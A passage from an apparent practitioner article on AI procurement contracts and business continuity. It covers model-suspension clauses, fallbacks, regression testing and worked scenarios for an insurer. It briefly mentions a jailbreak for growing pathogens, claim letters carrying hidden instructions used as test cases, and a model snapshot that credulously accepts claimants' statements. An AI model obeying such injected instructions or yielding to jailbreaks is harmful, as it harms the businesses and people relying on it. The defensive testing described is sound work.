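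Some of these rules conflict in an emergency. If the seller becomes aware of an "AI Hazard", something that could plausibly lead to harm, it must stop the system immediately. But the 90-day rule also applies to error corrections, so even if the seller has a corrected model two days later, the buyer could be without a working system for three months unless the buyer agreed to a shorter wait. Another clause requires the seller to repair faults that the buyer reports, with a suggested deadline of five business days. The template also requires a circuit breaker that can stop the system, but forbids the seller from inserting code that would shut it down.

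The definition of a hazard is also broad. Almost every model has some jailbreak that could plausibly lead to harm, so a literal reading would keep most of them switched off. The ambulance dispatch centre would have to stop using its model at once, even though a four-hour handover would be safer. An agency using the template should exempt urgent safety corrections from the 90 days, test them as soon as they arrive, and allow a handover when stopping immediately would be more dangerous.

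The template's rules on events outside a party's control are worth copying for legal orders. The affected party must explain the event, estimate how long it will last and report progress every week. Payments that depend on the missing service stop during the interruption, and the other party can end the contract after 60 days. The Digital Transformation Agency's template only suspends those payments, so a buyer should add that it will never owe them for the days without service.

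Private businesses can borrow from these documents. In *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* (2025), the law firm Hogan Lovells made that point about the earlier Australian clauses that the template builds on. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists other starting points, including a vendor agreement from the GovAI Coalition.

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya published two days after the order against Fable 5, warned that most AI contracts let providers suspend service to comply with regulation. It advised customers to check what remedies they had but didn't propose any contract wording. Shelkey's *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reported that buyers were asking for accuracy thresholds, duties to fix poor results and continued access while a contract winds down, and that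 vendors were resisting some of these terms. The article doesn't discuss suspension or safety changes, and a duty to fix poor results could even push a provider to change a model that the customer had already tested.

Another National Law Review article recommends a mechanism for updating the contract after a major model change. This is sensible for planned upgrades, but too slow for an emergency unless the parties have already agreed what happens while they negotiate.

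### The customer's continuity plan

The plan starts with a list of every place where the business uses a model. Greenberg Traurig recommends checking model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings, including those in test systems. For each use, the insurer should record the exact model name its software requests, the platform and account, the data sent, and who is responsible.

The list should include models inside software bought from other companies. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's advice on the June shutdown, suggests asking suppliers which models their products contain, how they will announce changes and whether they have tested fallbacks. An insurer with a good replacement for its claims model could still lose its call centre if a supplier built the telephone software on Fable 5.

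The second step is to choose a fallback and test it. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* advises firms not to let anything critical depend on one tool or model. Which fallback model the customer needs depends on the kind of interruption.

| Fallback | If a filter blocks a request | If the provider withdraws the model | If the provider suspends the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
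| Another model from the same provider | Often works | Works, unless the danger or order affects it too | Fails |
| The same model on a cloud platform | Usually fails, because the provider's filters apply there too | Usually fails | May work, since the cloud company controls access |
| Another company's model | Often works | Usually works | Works |
| The customer's own staff | Works, but slowly | Works, but slowly | Works, but slowly |

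A model from the same provider is probably the easiest first backup, because it needs few software changes. A customer that can't tolerate losing its account should also have a contract with a second provider. Forrester recommends software that can redirect work between providers, but warns that models behave differently. Before using this software, the insurer has to check that its privacy rules and promises to customers allow it to send the data elsewhere.

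The fallback also needs enough capacity. Windsurf had other suppliers of Claude when Anthropic cut it off, but they couldn't immediately meet the demand. Windsurf removed direct access for free users, let people connect with their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An insurer should decide beforehand which work comes first, perhaps urgent medical claims, and reserve enough capacity for it.

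The third step is to keep a regression test set, a fixed collection of examples used to check whether a new model still does the old one's job. The insurer could save 500 past claims with the answers its experienced staff agreed on. If the old model refers 20 of them to fraud investigators and the fallback refers 30, staff can examine the claims the two models treated differently and decide which model was right.

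A random sample will often miss rare faults. If a model fails badly on one claim in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 will reveal it. The insurer should add cases it knows are difficult, such as letters with hidden instructions, claims that mention toxins and forms in other languages. It can use the same set for the weekly check for silent changes, which should also cover the fallback.

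Fourth, the insurer has to decide who may switch models. One person on each shift should be able to do so within minutes, without calling a meeting, and should know whom to tell. Switching back can wait until the person who approves it has seen the test results. The insurer should keep a record of both switches because, as Greenberg Traurig notes, it may later need to show when it stopped using a model and what replaced it.

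The last step is to rehearse an interruption. Mishcon de Reya suggests planning for 48 hours' notice or less, but the June order gave customers none, so the rehearsal should start with the model already stopped. The insurer could block access to the model in a test system, then measure how long the switch takes and how many claims go missing. In a second exercise, the model should return empty answers without an error.

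The rehearsal should include the contracts. The website Terms.Law recommends testing whether the business can export its prompts and data, and aligning its promises to customers with its provider's obligations. If the insurer has promised every claimant a decision in five days, but its provider may suspend the model for three weeks without liability, the insurer bears the loss from any late decisions.

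### Running the clause

In the first test of the clause, the provider moves an alias to a new snapshot on Monday. The new model treats whatever claimants write as true, and the insurer begins paying false claims. By Tuesday morning several customers have complained, and at 10 a.m. the provider reproduces the fault. The provider can use the dangerous-behaviour trigger because the fault seriously harms property, even if no safety score has crossed a threshold.

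The provider has to warn the insurer by 2 p.m., and the insurer puts staff on the affected claims. A rollback is the least disruptive measure that would work, but the provider must first check the old snapshot for the same fault, since OpenAI's rollback in 2025 restored a model that was also sycophantic. If the old snapshot passes, the insurer can return to a model it has already tested. If it fails, the insurer uses its fallback. The clause doesn't reimburse the false claims paid on Monday, because they resulted from the fault and not from the correction. The insurer would have to seek that money under the rest of the contract.

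In the second test, somebody finds a jailbreak for growing pathogens, and the provider tightens its biology filter overnight. A smaller insurer sends the model 10,000 claims a month, and the filter now blocks about ten of them a day, or 3%, up from less than one a day. The provider tells the insurer within four hours that the filter has changed, without describing the jailbreak. The insurer sends the blocked claims to its fallback and saves copies for the provider to review.

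The provider must then look for a milder measure. Since the insurer only sorts claims, the provider might give it a looser filter or retrain the filter on harmless claims that mention toxins. If the provider does neither and the insurer is still losing more than 1% of its permitted requests after 14 days, the insurer may leave without paying for the rest of its commitment. It would probably stay, because ten claims a day take one person only about an hour.

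The third test repeats the order of June 2026, which arrives on a Friday evening. The legal-order trigger lets the provider disconnect everyone at first, because the provider can't tell which users are foreign nationals. That night the provider has to name the trigger, tell customers which models are affected and offer its closest safe alternative. Forrester points out that the law may forbid a provider to give notice. The insurer would then have to rely on its own monitoring to detect the failure.

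The provider must keep looking for a narrower way to comply with the order. If the insurer with the $1.2 million commitment offers proof on Monday that every user is a citizen, the provider must consider it, but may refuse if it can't check the proof well enough to satisfy the government. From the eleventh day, the insurer may leave. If it stays for all 18 days without using the substitute, it receives the $59,000 credit. When the order ends, the provider has 24 hours to restore the model at the old price and usage limits.
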